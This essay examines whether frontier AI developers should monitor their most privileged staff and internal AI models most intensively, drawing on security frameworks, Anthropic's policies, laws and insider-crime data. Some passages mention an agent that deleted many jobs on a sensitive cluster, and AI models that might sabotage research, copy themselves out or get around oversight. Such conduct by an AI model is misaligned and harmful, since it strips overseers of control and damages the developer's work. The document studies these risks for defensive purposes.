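# Should AI developers monitor their most privileged staff and models most intensively?

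## What would it mean to monitor people and models in proportion to their power?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Inside such a company, a fairly small number of people can copy a finished model, change one that is still in training, or switch off the software that restricts its behaviour. AI models used inside the company can increasingly do some of the same things. Insider-risk management is the branch of security that deals with harm from those an organisation has already given access. One question for a frontier developer is whether to monitor all people and models equally or to monitor most closely those that could do the most damage.

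### What a developer guards

The most obvious asset is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals a copy and has enough computing power can run the model, and could escape whatever restrictions the developer had put on its use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights the company keeps to itself, at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the possible thieves range from amateur hackers to nation-states.

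The know-how used to produce a model's weights is harder to protect than the weights themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains why. Weights can sit on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, chat channels and people's heads, and some of the most valuable ideas fit into a short conversation. Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately. A stolen training method helps only a group with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though such a group can then use it for every model it builds afterwards. Know-how is also harder to monitor, because a log can show that someone copied an enormous file but not what someone mentioned at a party.

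Besides preventing theft, a developer has to protect its training code, its safety tests and the safeguards on running models from being quietly altered, which can happen without anything leaving the company. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) use public documents to describe a generic frontier company. They treat the loss of human control over infrastructure and code as the harm most distinctive of companies that let AI systems change both. This loss can build up over many small changes, without any one dramatic failure.

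Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before their release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems available only to the company that built them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out models that customers can also use. It defines internal deployment by task instead, and includes any model that does AI research, generates training data, runs evaluations or maintains the company's core infrastructure. The definition by task seems the better guide for monitoring, because the harm a model can do depends on what the company has connected it to, and hardly at all on whether the public can also buy it.

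An internal model may also lack the safeguards of the public one. Stix and colleagues explain that developers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. So even an employee who can run such a model but not copy it has access that no customer has.

### Who can reach it, and who can give orders

An insider is a person, or an AI model, with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or knowledge. Official definitions do not quite match this one or each other. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers "any person" who has or had such access, including contractors, repair staff and former employees, but not software. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an insider as an "entity", which leaves room for software, but only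 an entity that already uses its access in ways its employer has not approved. An insider-risk programme also needs a word for the honest majority, which NIST's definition excludes.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that AI models with authorised access count as insiders. Official practice does not yet reflect this view. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that CISA's September 2026 revision of its guide for insider-threat programmes covers AI as a means of deceiving employees, but not AI systems as insiders.

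Access is what an insider can read, copy, change or run. Infrastructure administrators, who maintain the servers, storage and user accounts, often have a lot of it. They may be able to copy a model's weights even if they manage no one. Senior researchers can start and alter training runs, and they remember much of the know-how, which no one can revoke when they leave. Security staff can reach the logs and the access controls themselves.

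AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools, can have every kind of access. An agent that reviews code can read about the company's methods and its oversight mechanisms. An agent that writes code helps shape the next model, and one with permission to merge its own changes can do so without waiting for an engineer. In 2025, Stix and colleagues presented this largely as conjecture because public information was lacking. A year later, Carlucci and colleagues listed autonomous runs of an hour to a day among the ordinary settings in which a developer's agents work.

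Authority is an insider's power to give orders or grant exemptions from the rules. Carlucci and colleagues describe a generic company in which an executive-level safety officer can approve the temporary internal use of a new model before its full audit. The officer can do this without touching a server, in which case the system logs would record only the actions of the engineers who carried out the decision.

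People who write the rules that technical controls enforce also have authority, though it is less visible. Published documents describe in some detail the mechanisms that block an agent's commands or confine it to a closed environment but, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, do not identify who decides what those mechanisms allow. A person who edits the list of permitted commands changes what every agent can do, even without access to the weights. Models can also have some authority when they assign tasks to other agents or when staff take directions from them.

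Privilege is access and authority together. Computer-security standards tend to use the word more narrowly. NIST defines a *privilege* as a right that any "entity" can hold, so an AI agent qualifies. But it defines a *privileged user* as someone authorised, "and therefore, trusted", to perform security functions that ordinary users may not perform, which fits an administrator well but an executive badly. "Trusted" here means that the company is vulnerable to what this person does, whatever their character.

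### Four tools, of which monitoring is one

Discussions of insider security often run together four different tools.

A company vets people by looking into their history before deciding whether to give them access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of security against ever stronger attackers. They place screening of new hires at level three, which aims to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. They place government-style clearance or an equivalent at level five, which aims to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says the commercial background checks used by most technology companies are insufficient. For a model, the counterpart to vetting is testing before the company puts it to work.

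Access limits reduce what an insider is able to do. Under the principle of least privilege, each insider gets only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. NIST's wording, reproduced in csf.tools' *03.01.05*, already covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users", so AI agents require no new principle. One way to apply it is "just-in-time" access, which gives an engineer a permission when a job requires it and removes it afterwards.

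Joint approval leaves the access in place but prevents anyone from using it alone. Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must approve or carry out a sensitive action. Requiring a human to approve an agent's unusual command works in much the same way.

Monitoring means recording and reviewing what an insider does. It lets someone discover a theft, or interrupt it if the review is quick enough, and it may deter insiders who know about it. Blocking an action requires access controls, though one program may do both, for example by stopping a forbidden file transfer and recording the attempt. A company can restrict access tightly while monitoring hardly anyone, or monitor everyone and still give a single engineer enough access to steal the weights.

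What the company records also matters. System logs record who opened which file, changed which setting or started which job. At level three, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include "user and entity behavior analytics", software that compares an account's activity with its usual pattern and flags departures. Reading messages reveals more than logging them does. If a researcher writes to a colleague at midnight, a log records that the message was sent, but reading it may expose a complaint about a manager or a half-formed doubt about a product.

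More intensive monitoring extends into private life, including finances, relationships and personal phones. Level four includes a duty to report relationships, strict rules on international travel and social media policies, and level five adds on-site living quarters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what protection at each level would require, but don't recommend that any particular company adopt it.

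These distinctions only partly apply to models. A model has no bank account or family to look into. But a company can keep a model's entire transcript, including the reasoning it writes out before acting, and no employer has a comparable record of a person. Carlucci and colleagues assume that the automated monitors in their generic company can read the whole transcript.

"More monitoring" is an ambiguous demand. It can mean reviewing a larger share of the same logs, or reviewing them sooner. It can also mean extending review to messages, and then to bank statements. Someone who favours closer review of administrators' logs may well reject financial checks on anyone.

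### Three ways to distribute it

Equal monitoring applies the same rules to a chief executive, an administrator and a new recruit. The company doesn't have to rank staff by how dangerous they could be, and senior people can't claim an exemption. But the same rules will still record some people more than others. If the company logs every use of the servers that hold the model weights, most of the entries will come from administrators doing their jobs.

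Monitoring that grows with access has official backing in computer security. A control in NIST's catalogue, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SI-4(20) Privileged Users*, calls for additional monitoring of privileged users because they can do greater damage than others. It leaves each organisation to decide what that monitoring should be, so an administrator could not tell from the control whether to expect another review of their logs or a new check on their finances. Applied to models, the same position would mean closer review for an agent that can change training code than for one that drafts meeting notes.

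If monitoring also grew with authority, it would reach the executive who never logs in. The useful records would cover the exceptions the executive grants, the audits they waive, the policies they change and the instructions they give security staff, while recording their keystrokes would be mostly pointless. Someone outside the executive's chain of command would have to read the records of these decisions, which is much harder to arrange than a log of server commands.

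The case for scaling monitoring with power starts from the size of the possible harm. *AI Security Priorities* warns that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. Only an insider with access to that research could do this, and spies looking for someone to bribe or threaten will start with the people who have it. Reviewers' time is limited, and an hour spent on an account that can copy the model weights protects more than an hour spent on one that cannot. The most privileged people are also best placed to get around other safeguards. An administrator can widen a permission and an executive can waive a second signature, and then a record that somebody else keeps and reads may be the only check left. The same is true of a model that can alter its own oversight. Monitoring based only on access would miss some senior people, because they can have a junior employee with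 a clean record do something improper for them. The burden of closer monitoring also falls on a small group, most of whom knew what they would be responsible for when they took their jobs.

However, the ability to do harm is poor evidence of any intention to do it. If hardly any of the most privileged are a threat, closer watching will mostly produce false alarms about loyal people whose judgement and goodwill the company most needs. They can leave for a rival. They are also the most likely to notice that a colleague has rigged a safety test or played down a risk, and someone who knows that a reviewer reads their messages may keep quiet about it. Close monitoring also creates new privilege. Whoever can read the administrators' logs and the executives' mail becomes a target for spies, and an executive who controls the reviewers could use them against others. Where a developer can cut access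 or require a second signature, it reduces the danger without having to guess at anyone's motives. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted split over the most burdensome security measures, but neither side generally denied the need for strong security or the harm it would do to productivity and culture. They disagreed about whether what a particular company has to protect justifies that harm.

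## How do AI developers watch staff with the most access today?

Much of what outsiders know about how frontier developers treat their most privileged staff comes from Anthropic, which publishes a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a log of every change to it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable frameworks, but their best-known wording on internal threats is general. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's requirement that safeguards withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". It also cites Google DeepMind's mitigations for internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control. Neither passage distinguishes between administrators and new recruits.

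### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. At ASL-3, it aims to protect model weights from most would-be thieves, including criminal gangs and corporate spies. For this standard, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) divides insiders into two groups. A "basic" insider has no access to the systems that process model weights. A "sophisticated" insider has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. The definitions depend on access rather than skill, so a skilled hacker in the marketing department would be a basic insider.

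Anthropic promised "robust controls" against basic insiders, but its standard excluded sophisticated insiders and anyone a foreign state had recruited or coerced. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so with this change Anthropic withdrew its promise of robust controls against anyone who could reach the model weights.

Anthropic explained the change in its log. One danger that called for ASL-3 was a model that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That danger grows with the number of people who can use the model without its safeguards, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on all kinds of requests, was more likely than theft to give many people that access. It also thought that so few employees could steal a model that they added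 little to the risk. The other danger was a model that could automate AI research. In that case, Anthropic was mainly worried that the model itself would commit sabotage, which it could do without being stolen.

This reasoning is strongest if a thief sells the weights to a single buyer. An insider who posted them online would give a model without safeguards to everyone with enough computing power, and nobody could recall the file. Having few employees who could steal the weights makes a theft less likely, but doesn't limit the harm if one happens.

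The exclusion also leaves ASL-3 short of a widely used outside yardstick. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
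| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

RAND researchers urged developers to authorise fewer people to reach the model weights and to set up insider-threat programmes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later used RAND's scale of security levels. Level three on that scale is separate from Anthropic's ASL-3, and only RAND's level is meant to defend against insiders who can already reach the weights.

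### Controls on the people outside the standard

Anthropic has nevertheless planned controls for these employees. A non-binding description from October 2024 included several levels of clearance, separate permissions for each role and a programme to encourage staff to report insider risks. Anthropic wanted to replace standing access to the weights with temporary access, which an employee would have to justify, confirm with a hardware device and get a colleague to approve. Both people and software would review who had opened the weights and other valuable secrets. The plans also included fake model weights as bait. Hardly anyone has a good reason to open such a file, so it can expose a thief without anyone reading the staff's messages.

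Under this design, monitoring increases with access, but only indirectly, because the company monitors the weights and records whoever accesses them. It doesn't need a list of suspicious or powerful people, and an engineer who moves to other work automatically stops appearing in the records.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second published risk assessment, lists ten controls on the company's model weights. They include approval by two people, limits on how quickly data can leave the network, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and central monitoring for unusual activity. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six, so an outsider can't tell whether the monitoring of privileged accounts is among the controls with known weaknesses.

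Anthropic still treated sophisticated insiders as out of scope in August 2026, but its justification had changed. In 2025 it argued that its models didn't warrant protection against them. In its risk report of February 2026, which Delaney and colleagues quote, it conceded that such protection "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In August it added that no other frontier developer had achieved it either.

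Records of what privileged staff do are also incomplete. According to the same commentary, Anthropic did not log the AI use of one employee who was working on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company learned that something had gone wrong only after one of the employee's agents deleted a large number of jobs. It has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agent, but its automated review of AI use still doesn't cover every employee or all use on sensitive clusters.

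In another incident, in April 2026, the insiders had very little formal access. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking abilities. They had access to it for about two weeks but never reached any weights, so even perfect monitoring of access to the weights would not have detected them.

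### Plans to record all critical work

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and stopped specifying lists of controls for future, more capable models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains a broader monitoring plan that the company calls "eyes on everything". Anthropic would keep central logs of all critical AI-development activities and use AI to search them for security threats, training that departs from its published principles, and concerning behaviour by insiders, explicitly including both people and AI systems.

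What such a system would catch depends on which activities count as critical. A change to a training run would leave a clear trace, but a manager's spoken instruction to hurry a safety test might leave none. Anthropic aims in its public roadmap to have such a system in place by 1 January 2027, and in October 2026 it still listed the work as unfinished. The company describes its roadmap goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments. It gives all full-time employees the full roadmap and publishes a redacted one, so staff can know more than outsiders about how the company intends to monitor them.

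The July version also narrows access to Anthropic's fully unredacted risk reports, which the company used to promise to all employees with regular clearance and now promises to at least 200 people. Anthropic cites the sensitivity of some of the material and the company's growth. The change will leave ordinary staff with fewer secrets to leak and make the smaller group more privileged relative to them.

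The policy's strongest language about senior people is in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry. These apply once AI can replace, or dramatically speed up, large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. Anthropic thinks a developer should then be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with maximal access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. Making that argument would probably require controls, monitoring or both for everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO".

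Anthropic commits to this column only under certain conditions. It would hold itself to a similar standard if it had such a model, or was about to have one, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon follow. If all its competitors with such models had strong safety measures, it would match or exceed theirs. Neither promise would apply in a close race against rivals with weak safety measures, which is also when an executive would be most tempted to set a safeguard aside. The company has said such AI could plausibly arrive as soon as early 2027.

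For the same stage of AI, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level four. It has also experimented with the kind of measures level five would need, though it does not use RAND's label for them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a small-scale simulation of isolated networks, with a few narrow channels for remote connections and matching physical security. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, mostly to measure how much they would slow people down, and had focused less on physical security. It planned to move systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon.

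A companion project checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This could expose an insider who secretly swapped in an altered model, and it requires no information about anyone's loyalty or private life.

### Investigators and earlier warnings

Developers are also hiring people whose job is to catch spies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence roles in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most such roles pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

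The figures show a rising priority, but not how many of these people watch colleagues. OpenAI, for example, advertised for a senior global security investigator with counterintelligence as a key skill, while Anthropic advertised for a threat-intelligence security engineer. An investigator may spend much of the week on employees, whereas threat intelligence usually means studying outside attackers.

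The evidence about Anthropic is more direct. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In its stock-market filing, it warned of applicants with false identities and of states or competitors that might pressure employees after they join. One reason to keep monitoring people who have passed a background check is that the check can catch a false identity but can't predict whether an honest recruit will be blackmailed years later.

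OpenAI has put more barriers inside its offices. Constantin reports turnstiles, "tented spaces" and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms, each with its own access rules. In August 2025, the company hired a global head of corporate security who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

Some former OpenAI employees think these efforts came late. In Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), five people familiar with the matter describe internal warnings that began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Staff took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. The article appeared after OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, so hindsight may have influenced some memories,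 but the warnings are hard to dismiss when five people describe them.

The warnings were about lax controls that might let outsiders, including foreign governments, obtain sensitive information. They are good evidence that OpenAI neglected security in general, but much weaker evidence that monitoring its most privileged staff more closely would have fixed the problem. Two people told Reuters that the company had begun to change its approach.

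### What the law requires

According to Delaney and colleagues, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. A developer may decline to sign, but must then show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

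California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which have nearly the same text, rely mainly on disclosure. Each developer of frontier models must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. California's law also requires developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights against tampering or unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. Developers must report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

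The two state laws require a company to follow the plan it publishes but set no minimum standard for that plan. A developer that published a plan for light monitoring of its administrators and followed it would seem to comply. None of the provisions that Delaney and colleagues discuss requires more monitoring of people with more privilege, or any monitoring of executives in particular.

### Reporting on insiders in confidence

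Delaney and colleagues propose a common format that would satisfy all three sets of rules and require more than any of them does. They organise the evidence on insiders by means, motive and opportunity.

Under means, a developer would assess how much more an insider could do with an internal model than with public ones, by comparing the models' abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking. It would also test whether the internal model refuses clearly harmful requests, even from authorised staff. Under motive, it would describe background checks for high-risk roles, list breaches of security rules whether or not anyone meant harm, and report how many people its insider-risk process had flagged, as far as employment and privacy law allow.

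The section on opportunity would be the most informative about privileged staff. The developer would state roughly how many employees and contractors can use an internal model, retrain it or access its weights, and how many can use versions with reduced safeguards. It would also state whether it logs all interactions with internal models and looks for unusual patterns. It would test its defences against an insider working with a foreign intelligence service, and report whether employees can seek help confidentially if someone is targeting them.

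Delaney and colleagues want most of this information to go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a detailed account of the defences could help a malicious insider evade them. That is a good reason to withhold the rules that trigger an alert, but a weaker reason to withhold rough counts of the staff with access. Those counts would help a thief very little and would let outsiders see whether a company was reducing access over time.

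Even a regulator would find some of the numbers hard to interpret. Delaney and colleagues count a low number of flagged individuals as evidence of safety when vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong, but a company that hardly checked its staff would also flag few people. The number is hard to interpret without results from tests in which someone poses as a thief. The proposed tiers are also based on access to models and don't account for authority, such as the power to exempt a whole project from review.

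### Whether executives are covered

Anthropic subjects some of its leaders' decisions to review. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, give final approval to each risk report. They must share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. The reports also examine temporary internal deployments that the officer allowed before an audit was complete. These checks cover formal decisions about models and would not reveal an executive who passed secrets to a friend.

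Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not disclosed whether their insider-risk teams review executives' devices, messages or outside contacts, who would receive an alert about a chief executive, or how many people can access their most valuable model weights. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, thinks executives need training to recognise manipulation and that other people need a way to step in when the boss won't listen. The clearest reported rule for senior staff at any large developer is Meta's, which limits access but doesn't require monitoring. Even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, according to a Financial Times report that Constantin relays.

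## Are the most privileged insiders the most dangerous?

The case for monitoring privileged staff most closely combines two claims, that they can do more damage than other insiders and that they are more likely to do it. The claims need separate evidence, because a developer could sensibly review its administrators' work closely even if it thought they were its most honest staff. AI companies have had too few known cases to settle either claim, so most of the evidence comes from fraud, sabotage and espionage elsewhere.

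### What executives' frauds cost

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for anti-fraud investigators, regularly asks examiners about occupational frauds they have investigated, in which people enrich themselves by deliberately misusing their employer's resources. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

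| Perpetrator's position | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

The typical executive's fraud cost more than nine times as much as an ordinary employee's, partly because it lasted almost three times as long. Dividing each group's median loss by its median duration gives roughly $6,000 a month for employees, $9,000 for managers and $21,000 for owners and executives. This calculation is crude, since the two medians needn't come from the same case, but it suggests that executives also take money faster.

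Executives can also steal in ways their staff can't. ASIS International's *Analyzing the Occupational Fraud Problem*, an article about the previous edition of the fraud report, attributes the higher losses partly to executives' access to financial statements and their power to make others falsify them. In the 2026 data, a fifth of the cases from executive and upper management involved false financial statements, compared with 3% from operations departments. The median loss from that kind of fraud was $1 million.

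Authority is probably only part of the explanation. Losses also rose with time in the job, from a median of $50,000 for people in their first year to $200,000 for those with more than ten years' service. An executive has often worked at a company long enough to learn where its controls are weak, and a long-serving accountant may know just as much.

The link between authority and damage may be weaker at an AI developer. The size of a fraud depends heavily on how much money the fraudster can approve or conceal, but a stolen copy of a model's weights does the same harm whether a director or a junior engineer takes it. Access matters more than authority for that kind of theft, though an executive could still delay an investigation.

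The fraud figures provide little evidence about technical access. Perpetrators in IT departments accounted for 4% of cases, with a median loss of $150,000, and those in research and development accounted for only 15 cases.

### Saboteurs who had already lost their access

Better evidence on access comes from a study by the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents of sabotage in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. It included cases in which an insider mainly wanted to harm an organisation or a particular person, and left out cases mainly motivated by money or the theft of information.

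When they were hired, 57% of these saboteurs received administrator access and another 33% received other privileged access. But when they attacked, only 43% had any authorised access, and 59% no longer worked for the organisation.

In 26% of cases, the employer had never disabled a departed worker's access. In another 31%, the employer had disabled the insider's access, but the insider still attacked. Saboteurs commonly used a colleague's username and password or an unauthorised account they had set up. Cappelli warned that some organisations try to remove a former administrator's access but overlook one gap, which the administrator then finds (quoted in PropertyCasualty360, 2005).

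Monitoring current administrators more closely would have missed many of these attacks, and closing accounts properly would have stopped some of them. Monitoring would have had a better chance of catching saboteurs while they were preparing. In 27% of cases, the saboteur took technical steps to set up the attack, such as installing a hidden way back into the network.

An administrator at a defence manufacturer moved the software that ran its production onto a single server and bullied a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. He also planted a "logic bomb", a hidden program designed to do damage later. After the company fired him for abusing his co-workers, the program deleted the only remaining copy of the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. He had made these preparations while he was still a trusted employee, and an independent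 review of his changes might have caught them.

Most saboteurs also had a grievance. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases, and losing a job was the trigger in 47%. About 80% of saboteurs had already behaved in ways that worried someone, such as arguing with colleagues or doing their work badly. Monitoring based on privilege alone would not distinguish administrators who have a grievance from those who don't.

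Keeney and colleagues studied only attacks on computer systems and data, which biased their sample toward technical staff. An executive who wrecked a project by giving bad orders would not have been included.

CERT found a different kind of insider in fraud cases. In slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2006), the typical fraudster is a current employee in a non-technical, non-managerial job who uses ordinary commands and their own password during working hours. Many of these people still had privileged access. A clerk with no authority over anyone may be able to do a good deal of harm by changing payment records.

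### Clearance, rank and motive among spies

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Department of Defense, keeps a database of Americans who spied. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) used it to compare 209 people by when they began spying. Of those who started between 1947 and 1979, 56% held a top-secret clearance or higher. Of those who started in 1990 or later, 39% did, and 43% had no clearance.

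The later figures are weaker evidence than they first appear that watching people with the highest clearances would miss most spies, because the offences had also changed. The later group includes more people whom prosecutors charged with acting as foreign agents or breaking export laws, offences that need not involve classified information. Across all three periods, 16 of the 62 people without a clearance had passed on only unclassified material.

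Of the others without a clearance, twenty-one had an accomplice with access to secrets, and one used an accomplice's memories. Ten relied on their own memories of secrets they had once been cleared to see, and two had kept documents to sell after losing their access. Altogether, more than half of the spies without a clearance relied on somebody's present or past access. Closer monitoring of cleared staff could have exposed some of the accomplices, but it would have done nothing about former staff who sold what they remembered. AI developers have the same difficulty with researchers who carry training methods in their heads to their next job.

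Military rank was a poor guide to who would spy. In the 1980s, 28 of the 35 spies in uniform came from the six lowest enlisted grades and only two were officers. But low rank did not always mean little access. John Walker, whose case led to the founding of PERSEREC, was a Navy radioman who worked with codes. He sold secrets for 20 years and became a millionaire.

Some people with high clearances were disloyal before they got them. In the 1980s, Cuban intelligence recruited a graduate student in Washington, who recruited her friend Ana Montes. Montes became the top Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for Cuba for 17 years. Cuban intelligence had also told another recruit, Kendall Myers, to look for work that would give him access to secrets. Spies like these sought privilege because it would make them useful; privilege did not tempt them into spying. This is a reason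 to check people again as their access grows instead of relying on the check made when they joined.

Herbig also tried to identify each person's strongest motive. Among those who started spying in 1990 or later, it was money for 37%, loyalty to another country or cause for 35% and resentment, usually about work, for 15%. Any of these motives can affect a junior analyst as easily as a senior official. Coercion was the strongest motive for 7% of the earliest group and for nobody who started in 1980 or later, even though captured spies have good reason to claim it. Herbig and her colleagues relied on press reports and other published sources, so their judgements about motive are rough. Still, the near absence of coercion suggests that developers should worry at least as much about staff who volunteer to spy or accept an offer as about those whom a foreign state blackmails.

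### Why these cases do not give rates

All three collections include only people whose offences were discovered, and none compares them with honest people in similar jobs. To know whether privileged staff are more likely to do harm, one would need to compare the share of privileged staff who offend with the share of other staff who do.

Suppose a company of 1,000 people discovers ten thieves, two of whom are administrators. If it employs 50 administrators, 4% of them stole, compared with less than 1% of everyone else. If it employs 400, only 0.5% of them stole, compared with 1.3% of the others. Administrators look several times more dangerous than their colleagues in the first case and less dangerous in the second, even though the list of thieves is the same.

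As a rough inference, privileged insiders probably commit more fraud and sabotage per head than other insiders do. Owners and executives committed 16% of the frauds in ACFE's sample, and they surely make up much less than 16% of the workforce in most large organisations. Nine in ten of the saboteurs in CERT's sample had started with privileged access, which few employers give to nine in ten of their staff. Herbig's espionage figures don't support even a rough estimate without the number of people who held each level of clearance.

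Bias in which frauds are detected and reported could push these estimates either way. If executives are better at hiding fraud, as the 23-month median suggests, many of their crimes never enter the data. But a company may call in a professional examiner for a large fraud and quietly dismiss a clerk who took a few hundred dollars, which would make executives look worse than they are. Employers will also catch more offenders in the groups they already watch closely, even if people in those groups are no more likely to offend.

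Even a reliable finding that privileged people offend at a higher rate would not mean that they are less honest. They have more chances to offend and more to gain by it, and a clerk with an executive's powers might have behaved no better.

### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The account below comes from the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) and is based on a criminal complaint whose allegations no court has yet tested.

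Around 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that someone had hidden it there in toilet paper about two days earlier, and that its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with government. The engineer, who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, was not authorized to enter the room or attend meetings there, but security cameras had allegedly recorded him near it on several dates.

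Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises more of the complaint. Before the recorder appeared, the engineer had allegedly used a productivity tool to ask about the company's addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. On 5 October he allegedly entered the conference room and seemed to look behind the television. That day, security staff opened a bag left in a different room and allegedly found a similar recorder alongside his wallet and identity card.

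Prosecutors also allege that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit the engineer for an AI project, and that the engineer said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). OpenAI fired him, but said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

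On 19 October, a magistrate judge ordered him held until trial. EconoTimes' *Judge Keeps Former OpenAI Engineer Alfozan in Custody in Recorder Case* (2026) reports that he then faced one federal count and that his lawyers had asked for supervised release. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) adds that his lawyers dispute the claim that he might flee. The law presumes him innocent.

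If the allegations are true, the threat to the executives came from an employee without access to their meetings. Monitoring the executives' own accounts more closely would have been useless, because none of them had done anything wrong. Watching the administrators who can reach the model weights would not have helped either.

Protecting the room worked better. Somebody found the device within about two days of it being installed, and cameras helped investigators connect it to a suspect. Such measures apply to anyone who approaches a sensitive place, including a cleaner or a visitor.

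The alleged searches would have been harder to act on. Employees ask about meeting rooms and calendars all the time, and a security team that investigated every such question would mostly be investigating people who wanted to book a meeting. The questions become suspicious only alongside other evidence, such as repeated visits to a room the person has no reason to enter. A developer that kept and reviewed detailed records only for its most privileged staff might not have had the evidence to connect the two.

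### Linwei Ding and Google's AI infrastructure

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer to help develop its supercomputing data centres, according to Courthouse News. Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026) says he worked on software to make graphics processors, the chips widely used to train AI, more efficient for machine learning. He evidently had valuable access, but nothing in these descriptions suggests he had much authority.

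Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, which prosecutors said he uploaded to his personal Google Cloud account. The material covered the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large AI models. In 2023 he founded an AI company in China. According to the Mountain View Voice, prosecutors told the court that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

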